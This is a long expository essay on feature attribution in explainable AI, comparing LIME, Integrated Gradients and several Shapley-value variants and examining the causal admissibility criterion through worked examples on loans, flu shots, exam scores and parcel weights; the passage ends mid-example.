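# Criteria for Feature Attributions, Including Causal Admissibility

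## What is a variable attribution, and what is it meant to explain?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a predictive model, that divides the credit or blame for a single output among those inputs. Feature attributions are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to give people usable reasons for what machine-learning models do. Engineers use them to find faults in a model. Scientists have also hoped to learn from them what drives a disease or a market, which means explaining something in the world rather than a model's output. The broader term, variable attribution, covers both uses and refers to any rule that scores each of a set of explanatory variables for its part in an outcome.

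For example, a bank's application form might ask two yes-or-no questions, one about a steady job and one about adequate savings. The bank's model would output 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and would approve half of all applicants. For an applicant with neither a steady job nor adequate savings, the model outputs 0, which is 0.5 below the average. One attribution method assigns the whole −0.5 to her lack of savings and nothing to her lack of a job. A second method assigns −0.375 to savings and −0.125 to the job. Both sets of scores add up to −0.5, and both come from formulas that people use.

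If the model's code ignores the answer about the job, a score of −0.125 for that answer looks like a mistake. But if lacking a job keeps many people from saving, the missing job may well be part of the reason for the refusal, and a score of zero looks wrong. Such disagreements are normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey concludes that every attribution depends on assumptions and that users should report them along with the scores. This is sound advice, but some assumptions may still suit a given question better than others, and we can't tell which ones without first stating the question.

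### The model's output and the outcome in the world

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. In the bank's case, this could be the refusal, which software produced, or whether the applicant would have repaid, which depends on her life and not on the software. Her job could matter a great deal for repayment even if it played no part in the refusal.

In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) distinguish models from real-world mechanisms by whether an analyst can run them. A model is "accessible" because anyone who has it can feed in any inputs and read off the result. Their example of an inaccessible mechanism is customer retention at a video streaming company, which depends on factors such as discounts, sales calls and bug reports. An analyst cannot rerun last year with fewer bugs to see which customers would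 have stayed.

The same score can be right for one explanandum and wrong for the other. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. Measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A standard attribution computed from such data gives carbohydrates a negative score. This score accurately describes a good predictor. If two patients have the same glucose reading, the one who ate more is less likely to be diabetic, because breakfast accounts for more of that patient's reading, and a good predictor lowers its estimate to reflect this. The score is wrong as an account of what causes diabetes, because eating a large breakfast before the test doesn't protect the patient from the disease.

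An explanation of a model's output, such as the refusal, can be about changes to the model's inputs or changes to the person they describe. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's true features from the inputs the algorithm receives. The two normally match, but a clerk could type "employed" into the form of someone who has no job. This would change the input without changing her savings or anything else about her, whereas actually giving her a job might change her savings too.

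### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Keeping these questions apart requires a way to describe causes. Most work on causal criteria uses structural causal models. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) define such a model by four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background factors, a function for each observed variable that sets its value from its causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors.

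For the bank, let $J$ be the job, $S$ the savings and $\hat Y$ the model's output. Half of applicants have a job. As for saving, suppose a quarter of people save whatever happens, a quarter never save, and half save only when they have a job, and that these habits are unrelated to who has a job. The model approves exactly those with savings. Then

$$J = U_J, \qquad S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U_S = \text{always} \\ 0 & \text{if } U_S = \text{never} \\ J & \text{if } U_S = \text{with a job} \end{cases} \qquad \hat Y = S.$$

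A unit is one complete setting of the background factors, here a pair such as (no job, saves with a job). It fixes everything about one individual case. An intervention, written $do(J=1)$, replaces the equation for $J$ with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual, such as $S_{J=1}(u)$, is the value savings would take for unit $u$ after that replacement.

These tools give three levels of causal question, and the bank gives a different kind of answer at each.

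Questions at the level of seeing are about how common something is among cases with a given feature. For example, three quarters of applicants with savings have a job.

Questions at the level of doing concern what would happen across the population after an intervention. If a windfall gave every applicant savings, the share with a job would stay at one half, because savings do not cause jobs in this model. But if an intervention gave every applicant a job, written $do(J=1)$, three quarters of applicants would have savings.

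At the level of imagining otherwise, we start from the facts of a case. The refused applicant has no job and no savings, and we ask whether she would have had savings if she had had a job. She cannot be someone who always saves, because she has no savings now. She must belong either to the quarter who never save or to the half who save only if they have a job, so the probability that she would have had savings is two thirds. This differs from the three quarters above because it takes into account what the bank already knows about her.

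The levels are also distinct in a stronger sense, because data from a lower level do not, in general, settle questions at a higher one. Lee and colleagues cite a general theorem to this effect. For example, imagine another population in which three quarters of people save only with a job and one quarter save only without one. Every survey and experiment would give the same figures as before, but the refused applicant must now belong to the first group, so a job would certainly have given her savings.

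### A common format for why-questions and for answers

The question "Why did the bank refuse her?" is still not precise enough. Lee and colleagues point out that a good answer to why US growth is 2 percent depends on whether the comparison is with an expected 5 percent or with a shrinking economy elsewhere. To make such questions precise, they define a why query, written $\text{Why}(y \mid e; X)$, which consists of a structural causal model, the observed facts $E=e$, the explanandum $Y=y$ (which must follow from those facts), and the set $X$ of explanatory variables that may appear in the answer. For the applicant, the model is the three equations above, the facts are no job, no savings and a refusal, the explanandum is the refusal, and the explanatory variables are the job and the savings.

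Changing any part of the query can change the answer. In one of their examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire follows. If only lightning may appear in the answer, "because of the lightning" is a complete reply. If the explanandum is the lightning itself, neither the dryness nor the fire explains it, and the reply should be that nobody knows. If the explainer has observed only the fire, a campfire could also have caused it. A more general version of the query also includes what the listener already knows. A doctor who knows that a patient has asthma learns something from hearing about a hard workout, while the patient's gym partner, who saw the workout, learns something from hearing about the asthma. Most of their analysis leaves out this refinement and assumes that the listener knows nothing beforehand and that the explainer has observed every variable in the model except the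 background factors.

The format for answers is what they call an explanatory variable attribution, a mapping

$$\phi : \Omega \times \mathcal W \times X \to \mathbb R^n,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of structural causal models and $\mathcal W$ the set of why queries. In words, it is a rule that takes a causal model, a why query and one of the explanatory variables, and returns a fixed number of scores for that variable, usually one.

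This definition is very permissive. A rule that always returns zero satisfies it, and so does a method that ignores the causal relations among the features. The permissiveness is useful because it allows nearly every method in use to be compared, with explicit criteria used to select among them. One such criterion, causal admissibility, requires an attribution of zero for any variable that could not have changed the outcome in any case consistent with the observed facts. The definition also applies to problems far from credit scoring. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat a learning agent's successive actions as the explanatory variables and its total reward as the outcome, to separate skill from luck.

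Methods that score sets of variables, or the pathways between them, fall outside the format. Theories of actual causation fit it only in a limited sense. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) ask which features actually caused a loan denial, and the answer for each feature is yes or no. These answers can be written as 1 or 0, but the numbers don't show how much each cause mattered.

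### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Two popular methods need nothing but the model and a choice of comparison.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the case being explained. It generates artificial inputs around that case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to closer inputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. If a bank's model uses only savings, and savings and job vary independently among the artificial applicants, LIME gives savings a clearly positive coefficient and job a coefficient of essentially zero. For more complicated models, the scores depend on how closeness is defined.

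Integrated Gradients, due to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), compares the input $x$ with a chosen baseline input $x'$, for instance an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from baseline to input and adds up, along the way, how sensitive the output is to each feature:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and the method requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For example, if $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, each feature scores $1/2$ from the baseline $(0,0)$. From the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

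### Shapley values

The largest family of methods borrows a formula from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. It needs a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every group, or coalition, of players: what that group achieves on its own. For $n$ players who together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

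$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Z \cup \{i\}) - v(Z)\big].$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds on joining the coalition $Z$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $Z$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution when the players arrive in random order. With two players it reduces to

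$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The scores always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, and a short list of axioms singles out this formula for any given value function.

In an attribution, the players are variables. Suppose the value of a coalition is the output one would expect after learning only the values of its variables. For the refused applicant, one expects 0.5 before learning anything. If one learns about the job first, the expectation falls to 0.25, a change of −0.25, because a quarter of people without jobs have savings. Learning about the savings then lowers it to 0, another change of −0.25. If one learns about the savings first, the expectation falls to 0, a change of −0.5, and learning about the job changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.125 for the job and −0.375 for the savings, which is the second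 set of scores from the start of this section.

### Three value functions

The formula does not specify $v$, and most of the disagreement is about how to define it. A model needs a value for every input, so defining $v$ requires deciding how to handle the variables outside the coalition. Here $x_Z$ denotes the actual values of the variables in the coalition, and $X_{\bar Z}$ denotes the remaining variables, which vary at random.

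Conditional Shapley values use $v(Z) = \mathbb E[f(X) \mid X_Z = x_Z]$, so the variables outside the coalition vary as they do among real cases that share the values $x_Z$. This value function is at the level of seeing, and the calculation above uses it.

Marginal Shapley values use $v(Z) = \mathbb E[f(x_Z, X_{\bar Z})]$. The variables outside the coalition $Z$ follow their population distribution, regardless of $x_Z$. This corresponds to the clerk who overwrites some answers on the form.

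do-Shapley values use $v(Z) = \mathbb E[Y \mid do(X_Z = x_Z)]$, where $Y$ may be a model's output or an outcome in the world. The variables outside the coalition respond to the intervention if the coalition causes them, and otherwise stay as they were.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority, where education raises seniority. When the coalition contains only education, the marginal version draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, as if a degree had no effect on seniority. The conditional version adjusts seniority to match education, but it also adjusts age, because graduates differ in age from other people, even though granting someone a degree does not change their age. The do-version adjusts seniority but not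 age.

Comparing the bank with a second one shows the difference exactly. The second bank's model approves everyone with a job and ignores savings. Like the first bank's model, it approves half of all applicants and refuses this one.

| Value function | Model uses savings only: job | Model uses savings only: savings | Model uses job only: job | Model uses job only: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
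| Conditional | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Marginal | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| do | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.5 | 0 |

The marginal score is zero for whichever answer the model doesn't use. The conditional scores are never zero here, because each answer carries information about the other. The do-scores depend on the direction of causation. The job gets a nonzero do-score when the model uses savings, because jobs lead to savings, but savings get zero when the model uses the job. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, found the same pattern for a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features. The unused feature gets a nonzero do-score if it causes the other feature and zero if the other feature causes it, although the data look identical.

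do-Shapley values require causal knowledge about the features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between conditional and marginal values as a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how all the features are related. Marginal values require running the predictor on combinations that may never occur, such as one where a third feature, defined as the product of the first two, doesn't equal that product. Marginal values also require a function that can be run, so they cannot directly explain an outcome that nature produced.

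"Interventional Shapley values" can mean either the marginal or the do-version. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal expectations are the interventional ones, because an algorithm's inputs can be set separately and do not cause one another. Much of the later literature and software adopted this usage, including the survey by Sarpong and Commey. Heskes and colleagues therefore chose the word "causal" for values that respect the causal relations among real-world features, and Jung and colleagues chose "do-Shapley" for the same formula, extended to outcomes in the world. Lee and colleagues then grouped all three papers under interventional, or L2, Shapley values. This grouping is harmless when no feature causes another, since the two versions then agree, but for the first bank it would hide the difference between a score of 0 and a score of −0.125. Software can also blur the terms. Kumar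 and colleagues note that the widely used KernelSHAP algorithm is defined with the conditional value function but actually estimates the marginal one.

### Averages and the individual case

All three value functions average over people, but a why-question is usually about one person. This mismatch is clearest when what needs explaining is an outcome in the world. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers default, and 30 percent would default if an intervention gave everyone the features of one particular borrower, who did in fact default. The do-Shapley values for that borrower divide up 20 percentage points, but the borrower's actual outcome is 90 points above the average. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge this gap and show that, under restrictive assumptions about the noise, one can assign the remaining 70 points to the outcome's own background factor. They add that explaining a particular outcome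 properly would require a counterfactual value function, which they leave to future work.

Attributions for a model's output add up to the right total, but calculating them still involves averaging. For the coalition containing only the job, the first bank's do-score uses the 25 percent approval rate that would hold if nobody had a job. Those approvals all go to people who save no matter what, and the applicant cannot be one of them because the applicant has no savings. Lee and colleagues propose replacing the other three with counterfactual Shapley values, which average only over units that match the observed facts.

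## When must a variable get a score of zero?

Suppose the first bank, whose model approves exactly those with savings, approves an applicant who has savings but no job. Her do-Shapley score for the job is −0.125, the average of two changes in the approval rate. If nobody had a job, the rate would fall from 50 to 25 percent, a change of −0.25. If everyone already had savings, taking away their jobs would change nothing. The score is wrong as a statement about her, because she saved without a job. She must be one of the people who save whether or not they have a job, so having one would have changed neither her savings nor the bank's decision.

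Causal admissibility, the first criterion Lee and colleagues propose, rules out such scores. It requires a zero for any variable that could not have mattered in any case matching the facts. Only one kind of unit matches the facts about this applicant, and a job has no effect on units of that kind, so her job must get zero. A refused applicant with neither a job nor savings may be someone who saves only when employed, so the criterion doesn't require a zero for that applicant's job.

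To state this formally, take a why query $w = \text{Why}(y \mid e; X)$ and one explanatory variable $X_i$ with actual value $x_i$. Let $Z$ be any set of the other explanatory variables, possibly empty. There is an absence of causation from $X_i$ to $Y$ if

$$Y_{Z=z,\;X_i=x_i'}(u) \;=\; Y_{Z=z,\;X_i=x_i}(u)$$

for every unit $u$ that matches the facts ($E(u)=e$), every choice of $Z$, every setting $z$ and every alternative value $x_i'$. An attribution $\phi$ is causally admissible if $\phi_i(w)=0$ whenever there is an absence of causation from $X_i$ to $Y$.

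The settings $z$ are needed because some causes change the outcome only when something else changes too. If it rains while the sprinkler is running, stopping the rain alone or turning off the sprinkler alone would leave the grass wet. But with the sprinkler off, the grass is wet only if it rains, so the rule doesn't force the rain's score to zero.

### Why a non-cause should score zero

The rule is motivated by a view of what explanations are. David Lewis (1986) argued in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means telling someone something about its causal history, the whole network of causes that led to it. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner. The crash's history also includes whatever caused those things, and so goes back a very long way. Nobody could recite all of it, so an explainer picks out a part.

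On this view, an explanation can be bad because it gives too little information, repeats what the listener already knows, or covers the wrong part of the causal history for the listener's purposes. It can also be false, as when it gives a nonzero score to a variable that had no effect. A score of zero for that variable is true, and it is also useful, since Lewis counted negative information as explanatory. In his example, a CIA man happened to be present when a dignitary dropped dead. Someone who calls this a coincidence names no cause but tells the listener that there was no plot.

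Many philosophers also value explanations for how well they would have let us predict the event. Kinney, in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, uses an example from Eva and Stern in which a girl asks her father why their football team lost, and he replies that it was losing by fifty points at the start of the fourth quarter. She could have predicted the loss extremely well from this fact, but she learns almost nothing from it about how the loss came about. Lewis thought that a good explanation should make an event look probable only if it really was probable.

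Anyone who wants scores to measure predictive value therefore has little reason to accept causal admissibility. Conditional Shapley values come close to measuring this, since they track how far each feature shifts our expectation. Causal admissibility is for people who want to know what caused something to happen.

### Causes that act through other variables

The formula that Lee and colleagues print is narrower than the one above, because its $z$ is always a setting of all the other explanatory variables at once. At the first bank, the job can't affect the decision once we fix an applicant's savings, so the job would have to get zero for every applicant, including those who would have saved if they had been employed. Any cause that acts wholly through another variable on the list would also have to get zero. This doesn't fit Lewis's view, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends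 on it "either directly or stepwise".

It doesn't fit the rest of Lee and colleagues' report either. Their proof that counterfactual Shapley values are admissible assumes that the variable has no effect under interventions on any subset of the others. They also use the phrase "holding fixed any set of variables" when discussing an example about exams. The later definition by Li and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original report, also covers every subset.

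One of Lee and colleagues' examples shows that the version with every subset is the one to adopt. An investor buys a stock instead of shorting it and makes money. The price was equally likely to rise or fall, so buyers and short-sellers do equally well on average, but this investor would have lost money by shorting. The choice affects the outcome only through a second variable, the sign of the return, so under the printed formula the choice would have to get zero. Lee and colleagues give it a counterfactual Shapley value of 1/2. (That is correct if the choice is the only explanatory variable. If the sign of the return is also included, averaging over the two orders gives 1/4.) Either way the score isn't zero, so under the printed formula their own method would break the rule that they prove it satisfies.

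The choice of version also affects what happens when an analyst adds a variable to the list. If every subset is allowed, a longer list gives more ways for an effect to show up, so adding a variable can remove a required zero but never create one. Under the printed formula, however, adding savings to the list could change a person's job from a possible cause to a certain non-cause.

### Shark attacks and ice cream

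Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with three examples in which common methods break it. In the first, which they credit to Janzing and colleagues, analysts want to know why an ice cream business had a profitable month. They record whether shark attacks, ice cream sales and profit were high or low each month. A single background factor, which we can think of as hot weather, is present in half of all months and raises both shark attacks and sales. Profit is high exactly when sales are high. In the month in question, all three were high.

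The conditional Shapley value for shark attacks is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[Y \mid \text{sharks}] - \mathbb E[Y]\big) + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[Y \mid \text{sharks, sales}] - \mathbb E[Y \mid \text{sales}]\big) = \tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac14 .$$

Ice cream sales also get 1/4, so the method splits the credit equally between sales and shark attacks. The do-Shapley value for shark attacks is 0, because intervening on them doesn't change sales or profit. Ice cream sales get the full 1/2.

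The conditional score goes wrong because it compares this month with other months. Months with few shark attacks are less profitable, but they are also cooler. The analysts asked about this month, and its profit would stay the same if we removed its shark attacks without changing its weather.

Janzing and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out in 2019, though without a causal analysis, that conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for unimportant features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also criticizes SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods, because it can give a positive score to a variable that is merely correlated with a cause. This is true of the conditional version, but the marginal version gives the sharks a score of zero because the formula for profit doesn't use them.

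### The flu shot

In the second example, both the conditional and the do-version fail. Alice gets a flu shot, catches the flu later that year, and wonders why. The shot never causes flu and often prevents it. One person in ten gets the shot, and who gets it doesn't depend on how they would respond to it. The population contains three kinds of people.

| Kind of person | Share | Flu without the shot? | Flu with the shot? |
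|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by the shot | 90% | Yes | No |
| Gets flu either way | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Never gets flu | 9% | No | No |

Overall, 82 percent of people get the flu. If everyone had the shot, 1 percent would. The score for the shot is therefore $0.01 - 0.82 = -0.81$. The conditional and do-versions give the same score because nothing affects both who gets the shot and who gets the flu.

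Alice had the shot and still got the flu, which could only happen to people in the middle row, so she would have been ill without the shot too. Because the shot had no effect on her, causal admissibility requires that it get a score of zero.

We now know that Alice is one of the few people for whom the shot does nothing, so a score of −0.81 describes the average person instead of her, even if it is meant to convey that she fell ill despite the shot. On the day of the injection, the same score would have been a good summary of what the shot was likely to do for her.

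(The text of the example codes flu as $Y=0$, but the numbers make sense only if flu is $Y=1$. On the coding in the text, the 90 percent in the top row would be people whom the shot makes ill, which contradicts the premise that it never does this.)

We can learn little about Alice from the score of −0.81. Suppose instead that the shot protects 91 percent of people, 8 percent never get flu, and the remaining 1 percent get it only if they have the shot. A clinical trial would find the same flu rates as before, 91 percent without the shot and 1 percent with it, so the score would again be −0.81. But in this population, everyone who has the shot and then gets flu is ill because of the shot. The score would therefore be the same whether the shot made Alice ill or had no effect on her.

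We can't tell these populations apart from the trial's results, so the zero in the original example depends on the medical premise that the shot never causes flu. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with loans. The do-operator can express how many applicants would succeed if everyone chose to repay over 24 months, but not how many of the applicants the bank rejected would have succeeded with that choice. Alice's question is of the second kind because it is about people who had the shot and became ill.

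### Sleep and exam scores

In the third example, a team of data scientists asks why a student, also called Alice, did well in a class. They have recorded whether she slept well before the exam and whether she scored high on it. Doing well in the class simply mirrors the exam score. An unrecorded background factor, good study habits, affects both sleep and the exam. Half of the students have good habits, and they all sleep well. The other half have poor habits and sleep badly. Students also differ in how the exam suits them:

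| Share of students | Good habits, good sleep | Good habits, bad sleep | Poor habits, good sleep | Poor habits, bad sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Low score | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| 1/2 | High score | High score | High score | Low score |
| 1/4 | High score | High score | High score | High score |

Only the first and last columns describe actual students. The middle two show what would happen if someone changed a student's sleep without changing their habits.

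At present half of all students do well. If everyone slept well, three quarters would. Once we know the exam score, sleep adds nothing. The do-Shapley value for sleep is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.75 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.125 .$$

The conditional value is also 0.125, because three quarters of the students who actually sleep well get a high score. Both methods attribute the remaining 0.375 to the exam score.

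Alice slept well, so she must have good habits. If she had slept badly, she would have moved from the first column to the second, where every entry is the same. Her sleep made no difference, so it must get a score of zero. The whole rise from 0.5 to 0.75 comes from students in the middle row with poor habits, who slept badly and would have done better with more rest. Giving Alice's sleep a score of 0.125 credits it with a benefit that only other students could have had.

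*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) raised the same objection to do-Shapley values a few years earlier. Its method holds the background factors at the values that produced the observed outcome.

The do-version correctly gives shark attacks a score of zero because they don't affect profit in any month, and an average of zeros is zero. In general, a variable that has no effect on anyone gets a do-Shapley value of zero. *Null importance* (2026), which separates several meanings of zero importance, proves a result of this kind. The flu shot and the good night's sleep do affect some people, but none who fit the observed facts, and an average over everyone mixes the two groups.

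Population averages can also give a score of zero to a variable that had an effect in a particular case. Kinney proposes a measure of explanatory power that must be zero whenever an intervention leaves the probability of the event unchanged. The probability of a profit is one half whether people buy or short the stock, so the investor's choice to buy it would have no explanatory power, even though shorting it would have turned this investor's profit into a loss.

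Alice's zero for sleep depends on study habits being absent from the list of explanatory variables. If the data scientists had recorded study habits and put them on the list, the rule would let us ask what sleep would do if her habits were poor, which means comparing the last two columns. In the middle row, sleep would then determine the result. Alice may well be in that row, so the rule would no longer require a zero, even though nothing about her has changed. If she is in that row, her habits and her sleep were each enough for a high score, a case of overdetermination like the rain and the sprinkler, and the shorter list leaves out one of the two.

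Lee and colleagues' example shows that sleep made no difference given her actual habits, and that an answer limited to sleep and exam scores should give sleep a zero. It does not support their stronger conclusion that sleeping well contributed nothing to her performance.

### What the rule allows

Causal admissibility is a weak requirement. Lee and colleagues point out that an attribution can satisfy it by giving every variable a score of zero in every case. Their second criterion, explanatory power, rules this out by requiring a nonzero score for any variable that gets one from at least one causally admissible attribution.

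The rule also places no limit on the sign or size of a score once a variable could have had some effect. In the altered flu population, where the shot made Alice ill, a score of −0.81 is admissible even though it has the wrong sign. Even a very small chance of an effect is enough. Suppose the shot protects nearly everyone, as in the original example, but gives flu to one person in a million who would otherwise have stayed well. The chance that Alice is one of these people, given her shot and her illness, is about one in ten thousand. The rule then no longer requires a score of zero, so −0.81 is admissible, although it is almost certainly as misleading as before.

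Remote settings of the other variables have the same effect. Li and colleagues describe an agent whose first action takes it down one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, its last action decides whether it gets a reward. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides. They argue that the last action on the luck branch deserves zero credit, and this seems right. But causal admissibility doesn't require it, because the first action is also an explanatory variable, so we may set it to the skill branch, where the last action matters. The zero therefore has to come from their scoring method.

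One could tighten the rule by limiting which alternatives count. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* sets one such limit for its own scores by requiring the alternative value of the variable under test to be one that the causal model could plausibly produce in the context. A similar limit on the other variables would deal with the luck branch if we regarded a different first action as too remote to consider. But someone would have to decide what is too remote, and the answer would probably vary by application.

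A good reason to keep the basic rule weak is that people who disagree about causation can still agree on the zeros it requires. Li and colleagues note that the major definitions of actual causation all require the outcome to depend on the cause under at least some setting of the other variables. If there is no such dependence in any case that fits the facts, the variable isn't a cause under any of these definitions.

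A stricter rule would lose this advantage. Suppose a building's lights are on because the mains supply is working, while a standby generator is ready to take over. The lights would be off only if the mains had failed and the generator had not been ready, just as the grass would be dry only if there had been neither rain nor sprinkler. Most people would call the rain and the sprinkler causes of the wet grass, but few would say that the lights are on because of the generator. A rule that gave the generator a score of zero but not the sprinkler would need a theory of how the two differ, which is one point on which the definitions disagree.

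## Irrelevant to the model, to the data or to the world?

Causal admissibility is one of several rules about which variables must get a score of zero. The others come from software testing, statistics and experimental science, and each is appropriate for some questions.

The function rule requires a variable's attribution to be zero if the model's output never depends on that variable, whatever the other inputs are. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's software uses applicants' postcodes needs this rule, and can apply it without any data about applicants.

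The association rule requires an attribution of zero if the variable is statistically independent of the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. It suits a doctor who wants to check that a diagnosis is based on factors with some connection to the disease.

The added-information rule requires a variable to get an attribution of zero if it adds no information about the target once all the other variables are known. A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test should use this rule. The test may be closely related to the disease and still be a waste of money, because cheaper measurements already provide the same information.

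The intervention rule requires a variable's attribution to be zero if setting the variable to any value would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. A health ministry considering a vaccination campaign wants to know whether vaccination would change that distribution, and it can find out from a randomized trial.

Causal admissibility is for people who ask about one case, such as whether Alice's own flu shot affected her illness.

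These rules conflict most often over features that a model does not use but that correlate with something it does use, and over features that a model uses but that have no connection to the target.

### Features the model does not use

Because KernelSHAP's marginal estimates don't match SHAP's conditional definition, other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was already right and that the error was in the definition.

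In their example, the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always a copy of the first. Learning $x_2$ first moves the expected output from $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$. Learning it second changes nothing. The conditional Shapley value of the second input is therefore

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac14 ,$$

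which is either $\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ and never zero, although the function ignores this input. The marginal value is zero.

The conditional scores break the function rule even though they satisfy Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets zero. The axiom applies to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$, and the second input does add something to $v$, since learning it reveals the first input.

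Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on pictures of colored digits, in which hue and digit were strongly correlated, and another on grayscale versions of the pictures. The second classifier cannot respond to hue, yet the conditional Shapley values for the two classifiers were identical. The do-Shapley value of hue was positive for the first classifier and zero for the second.

Some people nevertheless want to give attribution to features that the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues call the dispute over this the "indirect influence debate". On one side they put Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature has influence if the other features can predict it. This view helps detect practices like redlining, in which a lender doesn't use race directly but uses neighborhood as a proxy for it. On the other side, Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model doesn't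 use.

Kumar and colleagues also object, on practical grounds, that scoring such features makes the scores depend on which ones the analyst lists. By their formulas, if a model adds up the effects of independent features, listing an exact copy of one feature halves that feature's conditional score. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature just because one also listed a harmless-looking stand-in for it.

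Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each side is right about different applications. Scores should be marginal, or "true to the model", if we want to know what a particular program does, and conditional, or "true to the data", if the program is only a tool for studying something else.

To show the difference, they trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index is zero, but the conditional score isn't, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses. They suggest that such scores could reveal a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature that its designers left out, though they concede that a simple correlation analysis could do this too.

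Their evidence for marginal scores comes from loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal score of feature $i$ in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and resetting the feature changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The result confirms that marginal scores describe edits to the application form, but it provides no evidence about changes to applicants' circumstances.

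The experiment for conditional scores used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional rather than marginal scores recovered more of the 40, because the conditional scores gave some credit back to genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal scores did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

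I read this as a weaker case for conditional scores than for marginal ones.

In the gene study, a method succeeds if it finds causes, and correlation is only a rough guide to causes. A gene that is merely correlated with a cause also gets a conditional score, so the ranking is useful for choosing which genes to test next but not for deciding which ones matter.

A third option is for scores to be true to the world, but neither marginal nor ordinary conditional scores are. Heskes and colleagues compared four causal structures that relate two features and produce the same data, including one with a hidden common cause and one with a feedback loop. Both the marginal scores and the ordinary conditional scores were the same for all four structures.

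### The weight of the box

A suppressor variable is a feature that has no connection to the target but improves predictions by canceling noise in another feature. The breakfast carbohydrates in the diabetes example were a suppressor.

For a simpler case, suppose a warehouse worker wants to know the weight $y$ of the contents of a sealed parcel. The worker has the scale's reading, $x_1 = y + d$, where $d$ is the weight of the empty box, and the weight of the box, $x_2 = d$. Heavy goods are no more likely than light ones to come in heavy boxes. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ always gives the exact weight of the contents.

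Contents weigh 10 kg on average and boxes 5 kg, and both weights follow bell curves with the same spread. One parcel has 10 kg of contents in a 7 kg box, so the scale reads 17 kg and the model outputs 10 kg. The marginal scores are +2 for the reading, which is 2 kg above average, and −2 for the box, because the model subtracts the box's extra 2 kg.

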